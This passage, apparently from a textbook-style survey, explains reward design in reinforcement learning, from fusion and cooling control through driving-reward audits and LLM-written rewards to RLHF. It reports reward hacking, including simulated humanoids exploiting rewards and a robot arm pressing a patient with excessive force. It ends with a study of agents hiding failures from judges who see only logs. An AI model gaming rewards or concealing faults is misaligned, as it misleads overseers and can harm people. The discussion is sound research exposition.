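The narrow reward halved the error in simulation but increased it by about a quarter on TCV. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so the increase could be due to chance. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistivity was near the edge of the simulated range and that the more finely tuned agent may have performed worse there.

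In the snowflake experiment, the X-point error on TCV was 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in the 2022 experiment. Some of that gain may have come from the updated training software, which had helped a good deal in the other task. The error in simulation was only 0.27 cm. On TCV, the plasma began to swing up and down 0.58 seconds after the agent took over, then escaped control. A better reward can help on a real machine, but by this point the difference between the simulator and the machine mattered more than further changes to the reward.

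Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their reward had three components, which measured how far the plasma's edge (on average), centre and X-point were from their targets. Each component used a scale from 0 to 8 cm, and SmoothMax combined them with α = −5. Over 11 discharges with the later controllers, the edge was mostly within 1.2 cm of its target and the centre within 0.7 cm. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally and 4 cm vertically.

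On the DIII-D scale those errors score roughly 0.78, 0.87 and 0.37, so most of the reward's weight was already on the X-point. The researchers attribute the error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which they had not controlled in training, so no choice of α could have fixed it. A different treatment of temperature in the simulator did help the later controllers, and changes in heating then no longer visibly disturbed the plasma's position.

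Trying out rewards takes time when the simulator is slow. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on logs of past discharges to serve as the simulator. Their agent learned in 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card, then controlled 17 coils on the Chinese HL-3 tokamak for 400 milliseconds. With training this fast, a designer could try dozens of rewards in a day.

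A reward can also be very simple. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained an agent only to keep the plasma at the right height on EXL-50U, a machine that belongs to the Chinese company ENN. If Zₜ is the plasma's distance above or below the midplane, the reward is

rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|

The agent receives a positive reward when the plasma moves closer to the midplane and a negative reward when it moves away. Without discounting, these rewards cancel as potential-based bonuses do, so their total is the first error minus the last. The agent could then let the plasma oscillate along the way without penalty, as long as it stayed within 5 cm of the midplane, the limit beyond which the episode ends. Discounting gives the agent a reason to reduce the errors sooner.

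The reward does not measure how hard the coil has to work, but the agent used less voltage than the machine's conventional controller in each of seven discharges. Average errors for both were typically between 1 and 5 mm. The comparison used neighbouring tenths of a second in the same discharge, before and after the agent took over. In a simulated test, the agent also used less voltage than a third controller whose objective explicitly penalised effort. However, the reward does not guarantee lower voltage. When the researchers added a correction for accumulated error, the simulated agent became more accurate and its voltage rose by about a quarter. In one discharge that Xing and colleagues show in detail, control got visibly worse once the plasma current began to fall.

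### Limits instead of prices

A weight in a reward, such as c in the server hall, is a price, and the operator may have no idea what it should be. She may find it much easier to name a limit, such as an average of no more than 20 degree-minutes of overheating a day, where a degree-minute is one degree too hot for one minute. The agent's problem then becomes

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

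where J_r is the expected return from saving energy, J_c is the expected amount of overheating, and d is the limit.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to let the algorithm find the price. It introduces a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, and trains the agent to maximise

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

After each round of training, it adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

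Here η is a step size. The penalty weight rises if the agent overheats the hall more than the limit allows, and falls if the agent stays below the limit.

Suppose slow fans use 10 units of energy a day and cause 40 degree-minutes of overheating, while fast fans use 20 units and cause none. Let η be 0.005 and let λ start at 0.2. The agent minimizes energy plus λ times overheating, which is 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 for slow fans and 20 for fast fans, so it runs the fans slowly. Overheating is then 20 degree-minutes above the limit of 20, and λ rises to 0.3. The total for slow fans is now 22, so the agent switches to fast fans, overheating drops to zero, and λ returns to 0.2. The agent keeps alternating between the two speeds, averaging 20 degree-minutes of overheating and 15 units of energy a day.

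No fixed value of λ would have produced this result. Below 0.25 the agent always chooses slow fans and breaks the limit, while above 0.25 it always chooses fast fans and wastes energy. At exactly 0.25 every mixture is equally good, including slow fans every day. The value around which λ settles is still useful to the operator, because it is the amount of energy saved by relaxing the limit by one degree-minute, here a quarter of a unit.

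However, the limit holds only on average, and on half the days the hall overheats twice as much as she meant to allow. If every day matters, she has to set a limit that applies to each day. The algorithm also finds the right penalty for overheating partly by breaking the limit, which is acceptable in a simulator but less acceptable in an occupied building.

### Live trials in commercial cooling

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water from a plant of chillers, pumps and cooling towers. Energy use is a natural reward for an agent that runs such a plant, but it does not work alone. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes a simulator for these plants, includes a practice task with no temperature limits, where the best policy is to run no chillers.

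Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, worked with the building-management company Trane to test an agent on two real cooling plants, one serving a university campus and the other a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step. The team also set 59 limits on the agent's actions, which it was never allowed to break, and 24 limits on sensor readings, where small violations were tolerable.

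They did not use a multiplier. They found it very hard to get people to name penalties for violations, and thought that training a policy network to respect all the limits would take careful tuning of the trade-offs. Instead, they trained a group of neural networks to predict the energy use and all 24 limited quantities separately. Every five minutes, the system considers about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the limits on actions. It discards any combination for which

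predicted value + α × uncertainty > limit

where the uncertainty is the amount by which the networks disagree and α here sets how cautious the system is. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest energy score, again allowing for uncertainty, and occasionally tries another to learn more.

The trials lasted three months at each site. The agent and Trane's own controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. The team had tuned Trane's controller beforehand, so the savings over a typical plant might be larger. Part of the saving came from sometimes running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which used more power in the towers but saved more in the chillers.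 The agent saved least in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was near full capacity and the agent had few choices.

The agent kept within the sensor limits about as often as the old controller did, but getting the limits right took a long time. Building managers could judge whether a given situation was acceptable but could not list every limit in advance. Some combinations of limits left the agent with no permitted action. Others were so tight that both the agent and the old controller broke them, and the team had to revise them with Trane. The temperature sensors also drifted over the months and jumped when someone recalibrated them, and a limit on a reading, like a reward based on one, is only as reliable as the sensor. Somebody still has to find out which limits matter, but limits are easier to discuss than reward weights because a building manager knows what temperature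 is too high.

There seems to have been little public follow-up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these two trials, and describes them as field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's better-known data-centre cooling as a confirmed example, because it requires a public primary source showing that the system used reinforcement learning rather than ordinary predictive control. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm resembles the one in Google's data centres, so whether Google's system counts may depend on how one distinguishes the two methods.

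### What a single number can express

All of these designs assume that some number would capture what people want if the designer could find it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Murphy remarks that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

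Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor refute it. They treat goals as preferences between possible courses of events, including gambles, and work out what those preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Four of the conditions are the classic ones for expected utility:

- For any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Preferences do not go round in circles.
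- Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles does not change which is better.
- No outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, so a small enough chance of it is always worth accepting for some gain.

The first and last are stricter than they sound. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing a reward rules out goals that cannot be compared and goals that cannot be traded against one another. A reward with a finite penalty for fire trades energy against fire risk, even though the server-hall operator may sincerely say that no amount of energy justifies any added risk. If the penalty is 100 points, the agent will accept a 1% chance of a fire for anything worth more than a point.

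The fifth condition concerns time and is easiest to see without discounting. One coin flip gives either two hot hours in a row or a single cool hour. Another gives either a hot hour followed by a cool one or a single hot hour. Across its two outcomes, each flip has two hot hours and one cool hour, so a sum of hourly rewards must value the flips equally. But if the servers tolerate one hot hour and fail after two in a row, the first flip has a 50% chance of destroying them and the second has none. The operator is therefore not indifferent, and no reward that depends only on the current hour's temperature represents her preferences. She can fix this by including the previous hour's temperature in the description of the current hour.

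In a related result, Abel and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a guard robot patrols a ring-shaped corridor. Its owner is happy if it always walks clockwise or always walks anticlockwise, but doesn't want it to turn back.

Any reward based on position and direction that makes both of these acceptable policies optimal also makes pacing back and forth optimal. If both policies are optimal, then walking clockwise and walking anticlockwise are both best actions at every point in the corridor. A robot that paces back and forth, walking clockwise at one point and anticlockwise at the next, therefore takes a best action at every step and receives as much reward as one that follows either policy.

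If the robot remembers which way it was walking, a penalty for turning round solves the problem. Luo and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. The building's rules required the chillers to share the work evenly over several weeks, which can't be checked from a single reading, and the team left the order in which chillers start outside the agent's control. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a given task and construct one if it can. But the algorithms require a finite process that the designer knows exactly, and no chiller plant meets that requirement.

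Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. A kitchen robot that maximised cleanliness, for example, would need to see, move, remember and plan. They say that one number can represent weighted combinations of aims, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk, in a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They regard methods that keep several aims apart as solutions to special cases, and prefer one general method.

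Vamplew and colleagues disagree and argue that agents should receive a separate reward for each aim. Adding the rewards together loses information. A fall in the total from 0.9 to 0.7 could mean that the hall got hotter or that the fans used more power, and the agent cannot tell which. And if the operator changes the balance between the aims, an agent trained only on the total has to be retrained.

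Silver and colleagues reasonably reply that the agent must choose one action in the end, so something has to settle the trade-off. A single number can do so if the state includes enough memory and the preferences meet the conditions above. This means a suitable reward exists, but the designer still has to find it. The practical evidence in this section favours keeping the aims separate for as long as possible. To make the snowflake's X-points more accurate, Tracey and colleagues had to change the reward and train the agent further. By contrast, the cooling system kept 25 separate predictions, one for energy and one for each sensor limit, so when a limit turned out to be too tight, the engineers could loosen it without changing what the agent had learned about the plant.

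## How designers write rewards and where they go wrong

The fusion and cooling teams had to revise their first specifications, and nearly everyone who designs a reward has to do the same. Designers usually propose a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, then change the reward and retrain until the behaviour looks right. This only tests the reward against what one agent happened to do, so a reward can pass the test and still have serious faults.

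### An audit of driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten closely and wrote to the researchers for details the papers left out. They also drew up eight checks for a reward, most of which a designer can run without training an agent.

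| Check | What the designer asks | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward give points for a manner of driving instead of a result? | 13 of 19 publications did this, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | Does it rank two trips as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | How likely must a crash be before staying parked scores better? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
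| Loopholes | Has the trained agent picked up a bad habit that earns reward? | A racing car clung to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | What do people care about that the reward leaves out? | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same thing? | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward until the agent did well? | All 8 teams that described their process had done so |
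| Incomplete description | Could a reader rebuild the task? | 1 of 10 papers fully described the reward, discount factor, end conditions and length of a time step |

Knox and colleagues consider a reward faulty if it fails their check on shaping, preference order, risk or loopholes. They treat a bad result on any of their other checks as a warning.

Textbooks advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how they think the agent should achieve it. The driving rewards instead gave points for keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and took points away for changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that such bonuses and penalties, known as shaping, don't change the best policy if they are derived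 from a potential function. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping offered this guarantee, or even separated the shaping from the rest of the reward.

Knox and colleagues tested how the rewards ranked trips by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for being entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. On a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes therefore earns about 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, while the parked car earns none.

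### Working out the accepted risk

Two of the nine rewards did rank the parked car higher. For these, one can calculate how likely a crash must be before staying put scores better than driving. One of the two comes from research on crossing intersections. The agent loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a good crossing takes 4 seconds and that time runs out after 20. The returns are then:

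- successful crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

Let p be the share of trips that succeed, and suppose the rest end in a crash. Driving and staying put score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The agent therefore earns more by driving as long as it crashes on fewer than about one trip in six. At that rate it completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so this amounts to a crash every 110 metres.

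The same equation gives the crash penalty needed to move the break-even point to one crash per 1,000 km. At that rate, the agent completes about 50,000 crossings for every crash. Each successful crossing scores 1.8 points more than staying put, so the penalty would have to be about 90,000 points instead of 10.

Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving scores better than staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans. However, most of these rewards were for simulated cars, and one was for a racing game, so those crashes hurt nobody. A low penalty also helps early in training, when the agent crashes all the time. If the penalty is too high, the agent learns to stay parked and never gets any practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true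 value as the agent's driving improves.

A reward can also be faulty in what it measures, whatever the size of its penalties. Suppose a car is rewarded for the share of each route it completes. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that finishes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car for their own commutes.

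They also suggest expressing every aim in money, so that designers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small reductions in the risk of death, which it valued at $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Designers could use a figure like that to justify the size of the crash penalty, but they would still have to decide how much completing half a trip is worth.

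### Fitting the reward to the learner

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the agent drove well. Watching an agent is a good way for a designer to find out what she left out of the reward. But if she changes the reward just to help a struggling agent, the new reward may suit only that algorithm, that simulator and that length of training. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the one she used while tuning has an advantage.

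In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examined how practitioners design rewards by trial and error. One test task, Hungry-Thirsty, was a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another, where the agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Practitioners struggled to write a good reward even for this task, and their rewards could end up fitted to one algorithm. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) later adapted the task in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*.

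Some designers wrote rewards that ranked situations by how good each one looked at that moment. For example, suppose a reward gives 1 point for a step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. The food and water are in opposite corners, six moves apart. An agent could eat for about ten steps until it gets thirsty, walk six steps to the water, drink, and walk back. Even if it never gets thirsty on the way back, it earns 10 + 7 × 0.8 = 15.6 points in 23 steps, or 0.68 per step. An agent that stands by the water and drinks whenever it is thirsty earns 0.8 on about ten steps out of eleven, or 0.73 per step, so the agent does better by never eating, even though the ranking looks reasonable.

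### Scoring a reward before training

It would help to catch a reward like this without having to train an agent on it. Muslimani and colleagues propose a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task ranks a sample of runs, and the designer ranks the same runs by the return they would earn. If P pairs of runs are in the same order in both rankings, Q pairs are in opposite orders and there are no ties, the coefficient is

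(P − Q) / (P + Q)

The coefficient ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change the coefficient, and neither does adding potential-based bonuses if the runs being compared start from the same conditions.

Suppose a driving reward gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points, so it ranks above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The other five pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Because the coefficient counts every pair equally, a reward can get most comparisons right and still favour a 10% chance of a crash over staying parked.

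In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs of Hungry-Thirsty and repeatedly judged which of two ready-made rewards was better. When they saw only the rewards, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when the researchers added a plot comparing the rankings. Participants also found the choice less demanding with the coefficient and tended to decide faster, but the differences in speed were not statistically significant.

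The test's setup favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own success measure, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. A real expert would make mistakes, and the comparison left out the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to choose all eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Everyone could see the return of each sample run, but only six participants also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

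The coefficient saved participants little work. Those who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the rest. The researchers then used an algorithm to fit the weights to one researcher's 148 comparisons between pairs of landings. The resulting agents landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as the agents of participants who saw the coefficient. Agents trained with Lunar Lander's standard reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

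### Misjudging what the agent can do

A designer can also write a bad reward because she is wrong about the agent. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) represents her expectations as limits on how often the agent should be in certain states. If she expects the agent to avoid a room, for instance, the limit is zero. She chooses a reward that would lead the agent to meet all her expectations if she were right about how the process works and how the agent behaves. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal in the real process violates any of them.

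In one example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor is mistaken about which is which. The reward depends on the agent's state and action, and the agent can't act after reaching an end state, so the supervisor can only influence its choice by rewarding one switch more than the other. Any reward that looks right to her sends the agent to the unsafe state, so no reward can satisfy her expectations in both the process she imagines and the real one.

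If the supervisor could reward the agent for arriving in the safe state, the wiring of the switches would not matter. This supports the textbook advice to reward results instead of methods, but that advice only helps with outcomes the designer has thought of. Mechergui and Sreedharan mention a person who wrongly believes a robot cannot jump onto a table, and so never penalizes the jump. The server-hall operator might likewise ignore the far racks because she assumes all the fans run at the same speed. An agent might infer some of her expectations from the reward, but she would not find the mistake by rereading it, because the reward is correct for the hall she imagines.

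### Rewards written by language models

Much of reward design consists of writing short programs and adjusting numbers, so it is an obvious job for a language model. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, gives a model a task description and the simulator's source code and asks for a batch of reward programs. Eureka trains an agent on each one and keeps the reward whose agent does best. The model then writes a new batch using a summary of how the value of each part of that reward changed during training.

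Trying several rewards at once helps because it is hard to guess which will work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes a run in which Eureka produced eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button. All eight passed the initial checks, but after training, the best agent succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did.

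Later systems change parts of this routine. REvolve develops several groups of rewards in parallel and, in its original form, ranks them by people's preferences between videos. CARD saves training time by first checking whether a new reward scores stored successful runs above failed ones, much as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does. RDA uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to judge frames from each agent's run.

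The researchers built a benchmark called BIRD to compare such systems on equal terms. They ran six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks in four groups, with the language model Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the systems trained 40 agents in each search, while CARD trained only four. REvolve did best on three groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the fourth. None of the others consistently beat the rest.

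They also tested 30 individual design choices on nine of the tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each agent that earned the most under its own reward during training
- summarizing the feedback given to the language model
- ranking rewards by whether the agent completed the task
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

The researchers then added a few simple choices to RDA. The two resulting methods ranked first and second overall, even without the tasks used during development. Elaborate search procedures seem to matter less than their inventors hoped, at least on simulated robots.

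Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because the language model mostly adjusted coefficients. Revision generally did not bring the generated rewards closer to the reference reward supplied with each task, and closeness hardly predicted a better score. These systems find rewards that train successful agents, but they do not recover the reference reward. They also automate the trial-and-error tuning that Knox and colleagues criticised, so they probably cause some of the same overfitting.

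### High scores and bad behaviour

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 video clips and rated whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. In HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Besides the problems with the language model's rewards, the reference reward was itself easy to exploit. The researchers wrote simple scripts that earned similar scores by making the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place.

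Another policy controlled a robot arm that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward but poorly on the benchmark's separate reward meant to reflect human preferences. At one point, the robot pressed on the simulated patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Both raters were co-authors and knew the study's purpose, but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings correlated well on completion (0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54), so small differences in naturalness mean little. This does not undermine the humanoid result, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for HumanoidBench were the lowest possible. The 3-kilonewton figure does not depend on the ratings, because it came from the simulator.

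Replacing the human raters with a vision-language model would not solve the problem. The model's ratings of task completion were least accurate for the highest-scoring agents, where they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human ratings. The model also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered, and the researchers discovered this only when people looked at the clips.

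Language models can already try dozens of reward weightings and read the training results, which is the most tedious part of reward design. Designers have little reason to do this by hand if they have a trustworthy score to aim for. But someone still has to decide that pressure on the patient's arm matters, make sure the score includes it, and set a limit on how hard the robot may press.

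## Learning the reward from human judgements

People can often recognise bad behaviour that they could not have described in a reward function beforehand. For example, a nurse who couldn't say how much force is too much would still stop a robot that was hurting a patient. Researchers therefore ask people to judge what an agent does, then fit a reward to their judgements. They have to assume what a judgement means, and if they assume wrongly, the agent can learn the wrong thing even if every judgement is sincere.

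### Scoring actions one at a time

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the score the person would give each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future scores, because Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered where an action will lead. The agent only has to work out which of its last few actions the trainer was judging. In fast tasks, TAMER spreads each score over the actions in a short window that ends 0.2 seconds before the key press, since people can't react any faster.

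Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines, while the other learning methods in the comparison cleared at most five. Some of those methods went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve their agents further.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but they had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route. People scored the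 first step of that route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 among those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 among those who had seen the acceptable dog and −10.8 among those who had seen the good one. Only the group with the bad dog differed significantly from the others.

People therefore seem to score an action relative to what the agent usually does, which is roughly what the advantage A(s, a) measures. MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm on this idea. It uses the policy-gradient formula with the person's score in place of R − b.

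The two algorithms can respond to the same "good" in opposite ways. Suppose the server-hall operator has praised slow fans many times, so TAMER predicts a score of 4 for slow fans and 3 for fast ones. The agent runs the fans slowly, and she presses "good" once, which counts as 1. Because 1 is less than the predicted 4, TAMER lowers its prediction. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for slow fans falls by 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5, to 2.5. This is below the 3 for fast fans, so the agent switches to fast fans.

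Now suppose she is training a COACH agent that already picks slow fans 90% of the time. For the one-number policy used earlier, ∇ log π is 0.1, so θ increases by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. This raises the probability of slow fans to about 90.4%.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same contrast on a small wheeled robot. They gave it many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for staying still. Under TAMER, the robot then drove forward. They had designed this test to expose TAMER's weakness, and one of them did the training. But COACH also learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simplest.

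COACH has the opposite weakness. If the operator presses "good" after every acceptable action, COACH makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it just did, as a policy gradient without a baseline would. The delay before feedback also varies. The robot's trainer needed a delay setting of 0.2 seconds, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) found that just over a second worked for its task and trainers.

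### Comparing clips

Someone has to watch the agent while it learns from scores like these, which is impractical if it needs thousands of hours of experience. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to stand in for the person (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

While the agent practises, a program picks pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the rewards the model produces. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving numerical scores.

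The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(R_A − R_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A, with slow fans, a total of 1.2 and clip B, with fast fans, a total of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the operator will choose A, but she chooses B. Training then raises the predicted probability of B, and the gradient for each total has size 0.69, the probability the model gave to A. If training could move the totals directly with a step size of 0.5, each would change by 0.345. A's total would fall to 0.855 and B's would rise to 0.745, which would lower the predicted probability of A to 53%.

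If she had chosen A, each total would have moved by only 0.155 in the other direction, and the probability of A would have risen to 75%. A surprising choice changes the model more than an expected one. In practice, training changes the network's weights, so the rewards it predicts for similar clips change too. This is how Christiano and colleagues were able to train agents with feedback on less than 1% of their behaviour.

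Accidental clicks also count as surprising choices. If A leads by 10 points, the plain formula gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 against anyone choosing B, so one accidental click on B shifts the totals about as much as any choice can. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the same click shifts the totals less than a thousandth as much, because it can be explained as an error.

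On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward itself. Human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective, though each human result came from a single run. Atari games were harder, and 5,500 human comparisons gave mixed results. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for. This took 900 of their own comparisons, which they made in less than an hour.

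People have to keep comparing clips as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. This happened because the reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

Developers of language models adopted the method and called it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They usually have people compare whole answers instead of video clips. By 2025, human judgements were one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists rewards for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for its models, and popular with users. DeepSeek also combined automatic checks with learned reward models.

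### What a choice is evidence of

The Bradley-Terry formula, as Christiano and colleagues used it, assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge how well the agent acted given its situation. They measure this by regret, the amount of return that the agent's actions in the clip gave up. If actions have predictable results, it is

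regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the return from a state if the agent acts as well as possible from then on.

For example, clip A opens in a cool server hall. The agent turns off the fans, and the clip ends just before the hall overheats. Clip B opens in a hot hall, and the agent cools it by running every fan.

| Clip | Value at start | Reward in the clip | Value at end | Regret |
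|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fans off | −20 | −1 | −26 | 7 |
| B, fans on | −26 | −5 | −21 | 0 |

Clip A has the higher reward because it uses less energy. People will pick it about 98% of the time if they choose by total reward, but less than 0.1% of the time if they choose by regret. A reward model that assumes the wrong basis for choosing will misinterpret every such choice.

To test how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a delivery game, with its rewards explained as dollar amounts, and collected 1,812 choices from 50 of them. On average, the regret model gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57% and the total-reward model about 54%, both only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. With small amounts of data, rewards fitted on the regret assumption led to near-optimal policies more often. With larger amounts, both methods always succeeded, although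 regret usually kept a slight lead.

That is decent evidence for the regret model in one small game, but a judge can only choose by regret if she knows what good behaviour looks like. An expert who watches the server hall might choose this way, while a visitor might prefer the clip with the lower energy bill.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose by regret but developers assume they choose by total reward. The fitted "reward" is then an estimate of the advantage under the best policy. TAMER and COACH differ on much the same question, which is whether a judgement describes an action's worth or how much it improves on some standard.

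Jeon and colleagues (2020) proposed a general way of stating these assumptions, called reward-rational choice. It treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people are more likely to choose options that do well under their own reward. A comparison is a choice between two clips, and a demonstration is a choice among all the ways the person could have done the task. The designer has to specify what the options were and what the person thought each one would lead to. If the operator did not know that she could slow the far fans separately, the designer cannot infer from her never doing so whether she would want to.

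### When judges see only part of the process

A person may also be wrong about what a clip contains. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse judges who see only part of what an agent does. In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. The judge sees only a log, in which a hidden failure looks the same as an installation the agent never attempted.

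A similar problem can arise in the server hall. Suppose a night without faults is worth 10 points, a night with a fault that the agent reports is worth 0, and a night with a fault that it hides is worth −20. The operator sees only the alarm log. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a probability q that the agent hid a fault, so she values the night at

10(1 − q) − 20q = 10 − 30q

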